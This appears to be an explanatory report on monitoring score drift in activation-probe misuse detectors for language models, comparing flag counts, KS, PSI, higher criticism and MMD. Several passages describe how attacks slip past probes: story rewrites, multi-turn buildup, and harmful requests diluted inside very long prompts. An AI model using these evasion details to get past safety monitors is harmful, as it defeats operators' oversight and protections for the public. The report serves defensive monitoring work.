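# Detecting score drift in deployed activation-based misuse detectors

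## What is an activation-based misuse detector, and what can change its scores?

An activation-based misuse detector is a small classifier, called an activation probe, that uses the internal computations of a large language model to give each prompt or exchange a misuse score. Companies that offer language models to the public run such detectors to find users who want help with, for example, breaking into computer systems or making chemical and biological weapons. A second language model could read every conversation instead, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the monitoring model is as capable as the one it monitors. A probe reuses numbers that the main model already computes.

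Developers fit a probe on labelled examples and then run it on traffic that keeps changing. Its scores may change over the following months. Score drift is any change in the distribution of detector scores relative to a reference sample, which is a set of scores from a period or prompt set that the operators consider normal. Drift can occur because attackers have started using the model, because many students have started using it, or because an engineer has updated it. Knowing how the detector computes a score helps operators tell these causes apart.

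### From hidden states to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state. In Beam, a model from Reflection AI, the list has 5,120 entries at the layer that the company's own misuse probe reads, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). No single entry means much to a human reader, but together the entries often carry information about what the text is asking for. A linear probe is designed to extract that information by computing one weighted sum of the entries.

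The standard recipe, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is to take a labelled dataset and train a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Training produces a weight vector w, with one weight per entry of the activation, and a constant b. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ … xₙ, the simplest linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested computes

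z = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b  and  s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·xⱼ multiplies each entry of xⱼ by its weight and adds up the results. The average runs over all tokens, and the sigmoid function then converts the total z, or logit, into a score s between 0 and 1. A logit of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. Live traffic doesn't resemble the training data, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean an 88% chance of misuse. Alfano and colleagues, for instance, gave harmful and benign passages equal weight in training, while misuse is presumably rare in most live services.

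A probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate language model on the same token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors built on medium-sized language models, and suggests using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive monitor.

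To turn the score into a decision, the operators pick an operating threshold τ. The detector flags a prompt when its score is at or above τ. Depending on the system, a flag may block the answer, or send the exchange to a second classifier. Four quantities describe how well this works:

- The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags.
- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags.
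- The flag rate is the share of all live prompts that it flags, benign or not.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscores a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold τ, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead someone running one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold may double. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In a test by Alfano and colleagues on 1,000 harmful and 750 benign security requests, their probe had a higher AUROC than a monitor built on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.962 against 0.953), but the monitor ranked prompts better at false-positive rates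 under 10%.

Choosing τ means deciding how many missed attacks one false positive is worth. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which false positives on ordinary traffic had weight 50, missed attacks weight 5, and false positives on innocent questions about security weight 2. Alfano and colleagues instead set τ so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the benign interactions in a validation set. The probe then flagged 5.44% of benign interactions and 94.1% of harmful ones in separate test data from the same sources.

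Such a budget requires a minimum amount of calibration data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent benign examples for a 5% budget at 95% confidence. If operators place τ just above the highest of m benign scores and the true false-positive rate is above 5%, the chance of seeing all m scores fall below τ is less than 0.95^m, which drops under 5% at m = 59. For a 0.1% budget, the same calculation gives 2,995. These minimums don't address the true-positive rate, and they assume that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as live traffic, an assumption that drift breaks.

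### Two systems in use

Google DeepMind developed its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini language models. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts because training on very long ones raised the cost 22-fold. They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. Several earlier designs failed badly in this test. The table gives error rates for four activation probes, each at one fixed threshold.

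| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Selected design | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The formula above explains the 99.13%. A harmful request of a hundred tokens inside a million tokens of harmless code gets about one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, so the score is almost the same as it would be for the code alone. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily, but its weights must still sum to one over the whole prompt, so harmless tokens can still dilute the harmful ones. Taking the highest value of a moving average avoids this dilution but can cause false positives, because a million tokens give many chances for a harmless stretch to score high.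 Kramár and colleagues chose a design that computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the largest. Their findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in Gemini, though they acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ protects its Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange and smooths its logits over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

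Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in a shadow deployment (it scored real traffic alongside the live service) from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole refused 0.05% of queries. The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the proportion of queries refused, which this report calls a flag rate. Anthropic's plainer account of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be a false-positive rate. The two rates should be close if misuse is very rare, but only the flag rate can be measured from traffic without anyone judging which queries were harmless.

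The system also has two operating thresholds, which produce very different numbers of events to monitor. In 10,000 exchanges, one would expect about 550 escalations and about five refusals. A change in the probe's behaviour would therefore show up in the escalation share long before it showed up in refusals.

Other developers have published similar detectors. Reflection AI's probe for Beam is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Alfano and colleagues cite OpenAI's activation classifiers, described in November 2026, as related work.

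### Four causes of drift

Live traffic mixes benign prompts with misuse. Let π be the share of misuse, F₀ the distribution of scores on benign prompts and F₁ the distribution of scores on misuse. The distribution of all live scores is then

F = (1−π)F₀ + πF₁,

and at a given operating threshold

flag rate = (1−π) × false-positive rate + π × true-positive rate.

Operators observe only the left-hand side of each equation. Any drift must come from a change in F₀, π or F₁, and one cause changes F₀ and F₁ at the same time.

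**A new mix of benign users changes F₀.** The benign distribution combines many groups, and a probe's false-positive rate can differ widely between them. With one fixed threshold, the Beam probe flagged 0.56% of benign coding sessions, 6.93% of benign traces from deployment data and 19.30% of benign traces from the security firm Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is rough, with a standard error of 8.57 points, and a language model labeled both sets of traces. If a tenth of the traffic on a coding-only service came to resemble the deployment data, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.56% to about 1.2% without any attack.

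*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same kind of gap with a jailbreak detector that reads activations. A threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign prompts flagged close to that share of a curated set, but it flagged more than 5% of prompts from real users, which scored higher. *Latent Undertow* (2026) showed that ordinary typos produce a large shift in the activation at the misspelled token, and that the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow. A typo can therefore change the score of a probe that reads only that position. Benign drift is a shift in scores caused by a change in legitimate use.

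**More misuse raises π.** Label shift is a change in only the proportions of the classes, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines it for model monitoring in general. If misuse makes up more of the traffic but the prompts within each class stay similar, the flag rate rises while the false-positive and true-positive rates stay the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) built its test streams for safety classifiers in nearly this way, adding one family of attacks to ordinary traffic and steadily raising its share to 0.30. That share is far higher than the refusal rate of a system that refuses one query in 2,000, so a monitor that catches a campaign of this size may still miss a realistic one.

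**A new kind of misuse changes F₁.** The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of plain short attacks. At the same threshold, it missed 42.46% of such attacks after a language model rewrote them as stories, and 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. It missed only 2.41% of already public jailbreak tricks, perhaps because the tricks look strange in themselves. Attackers who change their method can therefore raise or lower the misuse scores even if the number of attackers stays constant. An attack campaign, a sustained run of misuse attempts that share an actor, tool or method, will usually change π and F₁ at the same time.

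**A changed model, prompt template or serving system can change both F₀ and F₁.** The probe's weights w are fitted to one model's activations. Retraining the model changes the activations a prompt produces, but the probe still applies its old weights. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that benign updates shifted the false-positive rate while AUROC changed little. The prompt template, the fixed text and markers that the system wraps around a user's message, also affects every activation.

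The serving software can also change scores, though it is a less obvious cause. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that production engines process pieces of many users' requests in one batch, and that the rows belonging to a given request change at every step. A probe therefore needs an exact record of which rows belong to which request, and a mistake could give one user a score computed from another user's text. This cause is easier to check for because operators can replay the same prompts, which is the idea behind canary prompts.

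The flag rate alone cannot distinguish between the four. Suppose 0.1% of a service's prompts are misuse, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 90%. The flag rate is then 1.09%. It rises to 1.18% if misuse doubles, but also if misuse stays constant and the false-positive rate rises to 1.09%. The full distribution of scores contains more information, but it can still have more than one explanation if F₀ and F₁ can both change. In practice, telling benign drift from a campaign requires evidence from outside the scores.

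### Why operators watch scores and not accuracy

Operators would like to track the detector's error rates, but to measure them they need to know which prompts really were misuse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles to getting labels for deployed models of any kind: labels cost money, they may need a human expert, and they may not exist yet if the model predicts future events.

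In misuse detection, missed attacks are harder to label than false positives. Reviewers look at what the detector flagged, so false positives eventually get labeled, but a missed attack sits among millions of unflagged prompts and stays unlabeled until another method finds it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. It reports that since June 2026 the technique had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Any true-positive rate computed from known cases before that misuse was found would have left those conversations out.

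Labels that do arrive can also be wrong. Alfano and colleagues manually reviewed passages that their probe had flagged but their labelling model had called benign, taken from interactions that contained harm elsewhere. Many of these passages appeared harmful.

Scores, by contrast, are available immediately for every prompt and take almost no effort to collect. But they are only a proxy for performance, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that only some shifts in the data make a model perform worse. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested drift monitors on text classifiers rather than activation probes, and says that his experiments measure detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

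Scores can easily drift without any loss of performance. A rise in π changes the score distribution without changing either error rate. If the operating threshold is 0.9, the same is true when a new group of benign users scores 0.06 where the old ones scored 0.02.

Loss of detection without visible drift is the more worrying case. By the mixture formula, if the benign scores and the share of misuse, π, stay fixed, any change in the distribution of misuse scores, F₁, can alter the share of live scores below a given value by at most π. With one misuse attempt per thousand prompts, that is a tenth of a percentage point. For example, the mean linear probe from the Gemini experiments flagged 1.05% of short benign prompts. If every attacker in a service with those benign users and that share of misuse switched from short prompts to very long ones, the probe would go from catching 86% of attacks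 to catching fewer than 1%, while its overall flag rate would fall only from 1.14% to 1.05%.

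## How are live scores compared with reference scores?

Operators compare n live scores, perhaps from the last day, with a reference sample of m scores. They compute a monitoring statistic, a single number that grows as the two samples diverge. Two samples from the same distribution usually differ somewhat, so the statistic means little until operators know how large it gets by chance.

The choice of statistic matters a lot. For example, a detector might normally flag 0.1% of prompts, similar to the 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. If an attack campaign then adds prompts that make up 0.1% of traffic, and the detector flags all of them, the expected number of flags per 100,000 prompts rises from about 100 to about 200. The increase would be obvious from the flag count, but the two most common drift statistics would barely change.

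### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

For any score x, let F̂_live(x) be the share of live scores at or below x, and F̂_ref(x) the same share in the reference sample. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F̂_live(x) − F̂_ref(x)|.

If 90% of reference scores but only 80% of live scores are at or below 0.02, D is at least 0.10. D depends only on the order of the scores, so logits give the same D as the scores computed from them. Logits are safer to store, because rounding can make many different high scores identical.

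With no change, D exceeds about

1.36 · √((n + m) / (nm))

in 5% of comparisons. This is the critical value at the 5% level. For the 0.1% level, 1.95 replaces 1.36. The 5% applies to a single comparison, and a monitor that repeats the test every hour will raise false alarms far more often.

For two samples of 100, the critical value is 0.19. If a new group of users makes up 15% of traffic and scores higher than anyone did before, the true gap is 0.15, so the test will usually miss the change. Small windows are common in research. Leong, for example, compared windows of 100 or 200 scores from text classifiers with reference samples of the same size, for which the critical values are 0.19 and 0.14.

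For two samples of a million, the critical value is 0.002, so the test detects differences too small to matter in practice. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. With the older share treated as exact, the p-value is 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 700 comparisons. The change is probably real, but it doesn't justify rebuilding a credit model.

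The result for the attack has a different cause. The attack makes up only 0.1% of traffic, so the gap between the true distributions can't exceed 0.001. With two samples of 100,000 scores, the critical value is 0.006. Each sample would need about 3.7 million scores to bring the critical value down to 0.001.

The test performs so badly here because it applies one critical value everywhere, although chance variation differs greatly along the distribution. In a sample of n scores, the share below x has variance F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, which is largest at the median and very small in the tails. With two samples of 100,000, a gap of 0.006 is 2.7 standard deviations at the median but 43 at the operating threshold, where only 0.1% of scores lie above. The live sample would need about 600 extra flags, a sevenfold rise, for the gap at the threshold alone to trigger the test.

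Statisticians have long known that the KS test is insensitive to changes in the tails. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) calculates the chance that each position in the sorted sample would cause a rejection by itself if nothing had changed, and finds that in large samples this chance falls to zero towards both ends. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an example in which five of 20 observations lie above the highest value that the reference distribution allows, and a KS test at the 10% level still doesn't reject.

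### The population stability index and its rules of thumb

The population stability index (PSI) compares two histograms. Operators divide the range of scores into B bins, often the ten deciles of the reference sample, so that each bin holds 10% of reference scores. If qⱼ is the share of reference scores in bin j and pⱼ the share of live scores, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

Every term is zero or positive. A bin that grows from 10% to 20% contributes 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Information theorists call this formula the Jeffreys divergence.

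Dashboards often colour PSI green below 0.1, amber from 0.1 to 0.25 and red above that. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. Lewis wanted to know whether a bank's current applicants still resembled those used to build its scoring model. He gave the cut-offs as part of an example and did not base them on a statistical hypothesis.

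Other sources give different thresholds for PSI. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) reports 0.02 and 0.10 as the common thresholds. The same two values also serve as a rule of thumb for information value, which measures how well a variable separates good borrowers from bad ones. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that information value and PSI are the same formula with different inputs, so perhaps the thresholds for one were copied from the other.

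Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that practitioners use the benchmarks without reference to error rates of either kind. The sampling distribution supplies what is missing. As Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, state it, with no change and reasonably large samples,

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) · χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

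When the score distribution has not changed, the average PSI is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for B bins and samples of size n and m, because the mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom. For ten bins and two samples of 100, the average is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which is in the amber range. The chi-square approximation also implies that PSI exceeds 0.1 in about five of six such comparisons. With two samples of 100,000, the average is 0.00018.

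Potgieter and colleagues simulated the rule directly, a million times for each setting. They treated the reference shares as exactly known and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. For ten equal bins they found:

| Live scores | PSI ≥ 0.25 with no change | PSI ≥ 0.25 when the true value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

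Comparing two samples of 100 is about as noisy as comparing one sample of 50 with a known reference, since 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. The first row therefore suggests that such a comparison would turn red roughly one time in four with nothing wrong. In the right-hand column, more data make the alert less likely because PSI settles near its true value of 0.1, which is below the 0.25 threshold. In large samples the rule only tests whether the shift is bigger than 0.25, which is rarely the right question for a misuse detector.

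In the attack example, the top decile grows from 10% to 10.09% and the other nine shrink slightly. The true PSI is 0.000009, a twentieth of the average PSI that noise alone produces between two samples of 100,000. An attack whose scores all fell in the top decile would have to make up about 12% of all traffic to raise PSI to 0.1, and about 21% to raise it to 0.25. A dashboard that relies on the banking cut-offs would therefore show no warning during any realistic campaign.

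The choice of bins contributes as much as the cut-offs to PSI missing the attack. With only two bins, one below the operating threshold and one above it, the same attack gives a PSI of 0.0007. That is 35 times the average that noise produces with two bins, though it still counts as no change under Lewis's rule. If bins are too narrow, one may hold scores in one sample and none in the other, which makes PSI infinite. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves out bins that are empty in the live sample. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each histogram with the average of the two, avoids the problem because it can't exceed ln 2.

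PSI can work well when its threshold comes from its sampling distribution. Nie and colleagues used it at eBay to check whether a randomisation system was dividing traffic evenly among 100 buckets. In 306 experiments with no fault, Pearson's chi-square test raised 31 false alarms, KS one and PSI none. In another set, they added small excesses to 33 experiments, on average enough to raise a bucket's share from 1% to about 1.09%. PSI detected 32 of these, KS 30 and the chi-square test all 33. However, the eBay rule treats the exact 1% shares as if they came from a second random sample, which doubles the threshold. For small shifts, PSI multiplied by the sample size nearly equals Pearson's statistic, so much of PSI's advantage over the chi-square test probably comes from the higher threshold.

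### Counting flags

The simplest statistic is the exceedance count, the number of live scores at or above the operating threshold. If prompts are independent and nothing has changed, the count in n prompts has a mean of n times the flag rate and, when the flag rate is low, a standard deviation close to the square root of that mean. For 100,000 prompts and a flag rate of 0.1%, the mean is 100 flags and the standard deviation is about 10. The attack raises the expected count to 200, about ten standard deviations above the normal mean.

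If the normal flag rate is itself estimated from 100,000 reference prompts, the standard error of the 100-flag difference rises to about 17, and the attack still stands out by almost six standard errors. Even 10,000 prompts can be enough. About 10 flags are normal in a sample that size, and an alert at 19 or more has a false-alarm chance of 0.7% and would catch the attack 62% of the time. The KS test needs samples several hundred times larger.

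Real prompts are not independent, so actual counts vary more than this formula predicts. For example, a student who rephrases one question thirty times can produce thirty flags. Counting flagged accounts as well as flagged prompts reduces the problem.

The example favours counting because the attack is rare and all its scores are above the threshold. Suppose instead that a model update raises every logit by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the logits follow a bell curve, the largest gap between the old and new distributions is about 0.04, and KS reaches its critical value with about 2,300 scores in each sample. In 2,300 prompts, the expected number of flags rises only from 2.3 to 3.2, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

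Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, note that a contamination of fixed strength visibly moves the average of a sample of size n only if its share is well above 1/√n. For 100,000 prompts, 1/√n is 0.3%, three times the share of the attack. As a rough guide, comparing whole distributions suits changes that affect much more of the traffic than that, such as a model update or a large new customer, and it can also detect changes below the operating threshold. Counting flags is far better for rarer changes that push prompts over the threshold. Most operators will want both, because each method can miss changes that the other detects.

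Some statisticians have proposed ways to stop large samples from triggering trivial alerts, but in a misuse detector these remedies can hide attacks. du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect-size index that doesn't depend on sample size, with a cut-off of 0.1. For the attack and ten bins, the index is only 0.0006. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any bin has moved by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance can't exceed the share of the smallest bin, so adding a separate bin for flagged prompts would limit the tolerance for every bin to 0.1 percentage points or less. DataEval's guide *Distribution Shift* describes a third remedy, in a software library for checking data used with image models. One of the library's tests treats any batch as if it held no more than 75 samples, so the average must move by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alert. An attack that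 makes up 0.1% of traffic would move the average that far only if its prompts were 200 standard deviations from the rest. All three remedies are designed to ignore small changes to the distribution, which is reasonable for loan applicants but not for misuse detection, where a small change can be an attack.

### Giving the tail more weight

A count at one threshold misses attacks that score just below it. Lowering the threshold includes them but also includes more ordinary prompts. If operators count the top 5% of scores in the example, they expect 5,000 with a standard deviation of 69. The attack adds about 95, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Tail-weighted statistics are a compromise that uses the whole distribution but scales each gap between the live and reference distributions by the variation expected from chance.

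The Anderson–Darling statistic does this with squared gaps. For a known reference distribution F it is

A² = n ∫ (F̂_live − F)² / (F(1 − F)) dF.

Dividing by the variance term from the KS discussion gives a gap at the operating threshold 250 times the weight of an equal gap at the median. DataEval's guide recommends the test for rare and extreme events, but warns that it may respond to noise in the tail that doesn't affect a model's performance.

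A² detects the attack with fewer prompts than KS, but the gain is limited because A² still adds up gaps over the whole range of scores, and most of that range contributes only noise. With no change, A² averages 1 and exceeds about 2.5 in 5% of comparisons. If the attack's scores are distributed like those of ordinary flagged prompts, the attack raises the average by only about 0.6 in a sample of 100,000. The average reaches 2.5 at about 230,000 prompts, whereas KS with a known reference would need 1.8 million.

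Higher criticism looks for the single most surprising threshold instead. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, turn Tukey's check into a search over significance levels. Applied to detector scores, it has three steps:

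1. Give each live score a p-value, the share of reference scores that are at least as high.
2. For each level α up to one half, compute √n · (share of live p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).
3. Take the largest result.

Step 2 takes the number of scores above a threshold, subtracts the number expected, and divides by the count's standard deviation. At the example's operating threshold (α = 0.001), the attack gives (200 − 100)/10 = 10. Searching over thresholds raises the critical value. In Donoho and Jin's simulations with 125,000 observations and no signal, the statistic exceeded 3.3 in 5% of runs. With one threshold chosen in advance, the critical value for the same 5% false alarm rate is only 1.6. An operator who doesn't know where an attack's scores will fall therefore needs about twice the excess to detect it.

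The table shows the example for 100,000 live scores and a reference sample so large that its own error is negligible.

| Statistic | Exceeded in 5% of comparisons with no change | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.0043 | a gap of at most 0.001 |
| PSI, ten equal bins | 0.00017 | adds 0.000009 |
| Anderson–Darling | 2.5 | adds about 0.6 |
| Flag count | 117 | from 100 to 200 |
| Higher criticism | 3.3 | about 10 |

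The 3.3 figure comes from a modified version of the statistic that ignores p-values of 1/n or less. Without that change, one extreme score can produce a very large value, and in the same simulations the original statistic exceeded 9.9 in 1% of runs. The weighting causes this because, as Moscovich and colleagues explain, the most extreme observations in a sample have a strongly skewed distribution, so dividing by a standard deviation doesn't put them on the same scale as the rest. They recommend the exact Berk–Jones statistic, which computes a proper p-value for each position in the sorted sample and takes the smallest.

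*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) showed that, in very large samples, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, without requiring that test's advance information about how common and how strong the contamination is. Some contamination is too rare and too weak for any test to detect. Donoho and Jin simulated samples of a million bell-curve observations, with 0.1% shifted upwards by two standard deviations, and higher criticism separated them clearly from clean samples. A similar attack would raise the flag count in a million prompts from 1,000 to about 1,137, an increase of 4.3 standard deviations. In 100,000 prompts, the count would rise from 100 to 114, which could be chance variation.

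The method takes little computation, since the main work is sorting the scores. Getting a good enough reference sample is harder. The theory assumes exact p-values, but all the p-values that matter depend on the top 0.1% of reference scores, which is only 100 scores in a sample of 100,000. The choice of reference can also change the result substantially. In Donoho and Jin's work on gene data, the p-value for a leukaemia dataset was about 0.00005 when they assumed a bell curve and about 0.01 when they built the comparison by shuffling the data.

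### Comparing the activations themselves

Every statistic so far uses only the score, and activations can change in many ways without changing a linear probe's weighted sum. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) states a theorem about this "representation blindness". If a summary of the data has the same distribution before and after a change, a test that uses only the summary detects the change no more often than its false-alarm rate. For example, if attackers switch to a style of prompt that the probe scores exactly as it scores ordinary traffic, no test on the scores can detect the switch, however many prompts the operators collect.

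The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the activations directly. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. The usual choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ drawn from the reference prompts and y and y′ from live prompts,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

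If the two groups have the same distribution, activations are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero. With this kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the result positive. Operators can find out how large the estimate gets by chance if they pool the two samples, split them at random many times and recompute the estimate for each split. Leong's evaluation, on embeddings from text classifiers, used 1,000 such splits of reference data.

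Song stresses that a test that can identify any change in principle may still have low power in a finite sample. When activations have thousands of entries, the distances between pairs tend to become nearly equal, so the kernel gives similar values for most pairs. The kernel width σ also affects which changes the test can detect, and it is commonly set to the median distance between reference points.

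The computation the test requires grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 prompts contain about two million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain 20 billion. For Beam's activations, the test compares 5,120 entries per pair. The operators must also store the activations. At two bytes per entry, keeping one token's activation for each prompt takes about a gigabyte per 100,000 prompts. Averaging over small blocks of data requires less computation, but Song notes that such shortcuts can change which shifts the test is sensitive to.

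Dilution also weakens MMD. If a share π of live traffic comes from an attack, MMD² equals π² times its value for attack prompts alone against ordinary ones. With this kernel that value can't exceed 2, so at π = 0.001 the attack contributes at most 0.000002. Chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n prompts, and 1/n is still 0.00001 at 100,000 prompts. Another method is to train a classifier to tell live activations from reference ones and check whether its AUROC rises above 0.5. At π = 0.001, even a perfect classifier would reach only 0.5005. Applied to all traffic, both methods are better suited to detecting a model update or a large change in users than a small campaign.

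Operators can avoid much of the dilution by comparing only flagged prompts. In the example, about half of the 200 live flags come from the attack, so π is 0.5 instead of 0.001, and a comparison with 100 reference flags involves only about 45,000 pairs. This doesn't help with attacks that the probe fails to flag, for which operators would have to choose the subset another way, such as by account or topic.

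## Which reference data should a dashboard use?

Every statistic in the previous section compares live scores with a reference sample, so the choice of reference determines what counts as a change. Operators usually plot several series on a dashboard and compare each with its own past values. If those values come from the wrong period or mix of users, harmless traffic will set off alerts, or an attack will look normal.

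### What to plot

| Series | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flag rate in the reference | Misses changes below the operating threshold |
| 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the logits | The same percentiles in the reference | Depend on few prompts |
| Full histogram of the logits | Reference histogram, through KS or PSI | Dilutes rare attacks |
| Any of these for one product, language or prompt length | Past scores from the same segment | Small samples and many charts |

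The 99.9th percentile is the logit that one prompt in a thousand exceeds. It can rise before the flag rate does if an attack scores just under the operating threshold. However, in a sample of 10,000 prompts, it depends on only about ten scores. Operators can also plot canary prompts, whose scores should stay flat unless the model or the software changes.

Splitting the traffic into segments makes concentrated attacks much easier to see. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day and normally flags 0.1% of them. A campaign that adds 15 flags to the usual 100 raises the daily count only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If all 15 are in a language that makes up 5% of the traffic, that language's count rises from about five to about 20, which would almost never happen by chance. Segments also help identify benign drift. If the overall flag rate rises while the rate within each segment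 stays level, the mix of traffic has probably changed.

The gain from segmenting disappears if the segments are too small. Four products, ten languages and five length bands make 200 combinations, each with an average of 500 prompts a day and one flag every two days. Plotting products, languages and length bands separately needs only 19 charts. PSI is a particular problem in small segments because it is noisy in small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from the same census data as the reference, so any alarm was false. With an alert at 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days when batches held 50 rows, but on an average of only 1.6 days when they held 200. KS raised them on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. A single test at the 5% level should produce 1.5 by chance, and KS may have produced fewer because census data contains many tied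 values. Every extra chart also adds chances for a false alarm, so the alarm thresholds have to account for the number of charts.

Operators must also decide whether to count flagged steps or flagged sessions. An agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps) gives the detector many chances to flag one session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of a flag, at least one flag will appear in 22.6% of five-step sessions and 40.1% of ten-step sessions. If users start giving agents longer tasks, the share of sessions flagged will rise steeply even if the share of steps flagged stays level.

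For agents, separating the user's requests from the model's actions is also useful. Alfano and colleagues label the two separately because a harmful request can receive a harmless refusal. If flagged requests rose but flagged assistance did not, that would suggest that more people were trying to misuse the model but it was still refusing them.

### Frozen, rolling and matched references

A frozen reference is a fixed sample from one period. A rolling reference covers the period just before the live window and moves forward with it. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, uses both and notes that the frozen reference needs much less computation.

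Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, describe a payment fraud system with a rolling reference. It compares the histogram of the latest fraud scores with the histogram of the scores just before them. By default, the live window covers half an average day of transactions and the reference covers three days. They found that very short windows gave noisy results and very long ones could hide small changes. They designed the system for sudden changes that happen within hours or a few days, which a rolling reference is well suited to detect.

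A moving reference window is poorly suited to detecting slow changes. With those window sizes and the service above, a live window holds 50,000 prompts and normally about 50 flags. If an attack suddenly doubles the flag rate, the live window has 100 flags after 12 hours, against 50 expected. After two days, half of the reference comes from the attack period, so the expected number is 75. After three and a half days, the expected number is 100, so there is no longer a difference to detect. Song notes that a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may miss a change once both windows contain only data from after it.

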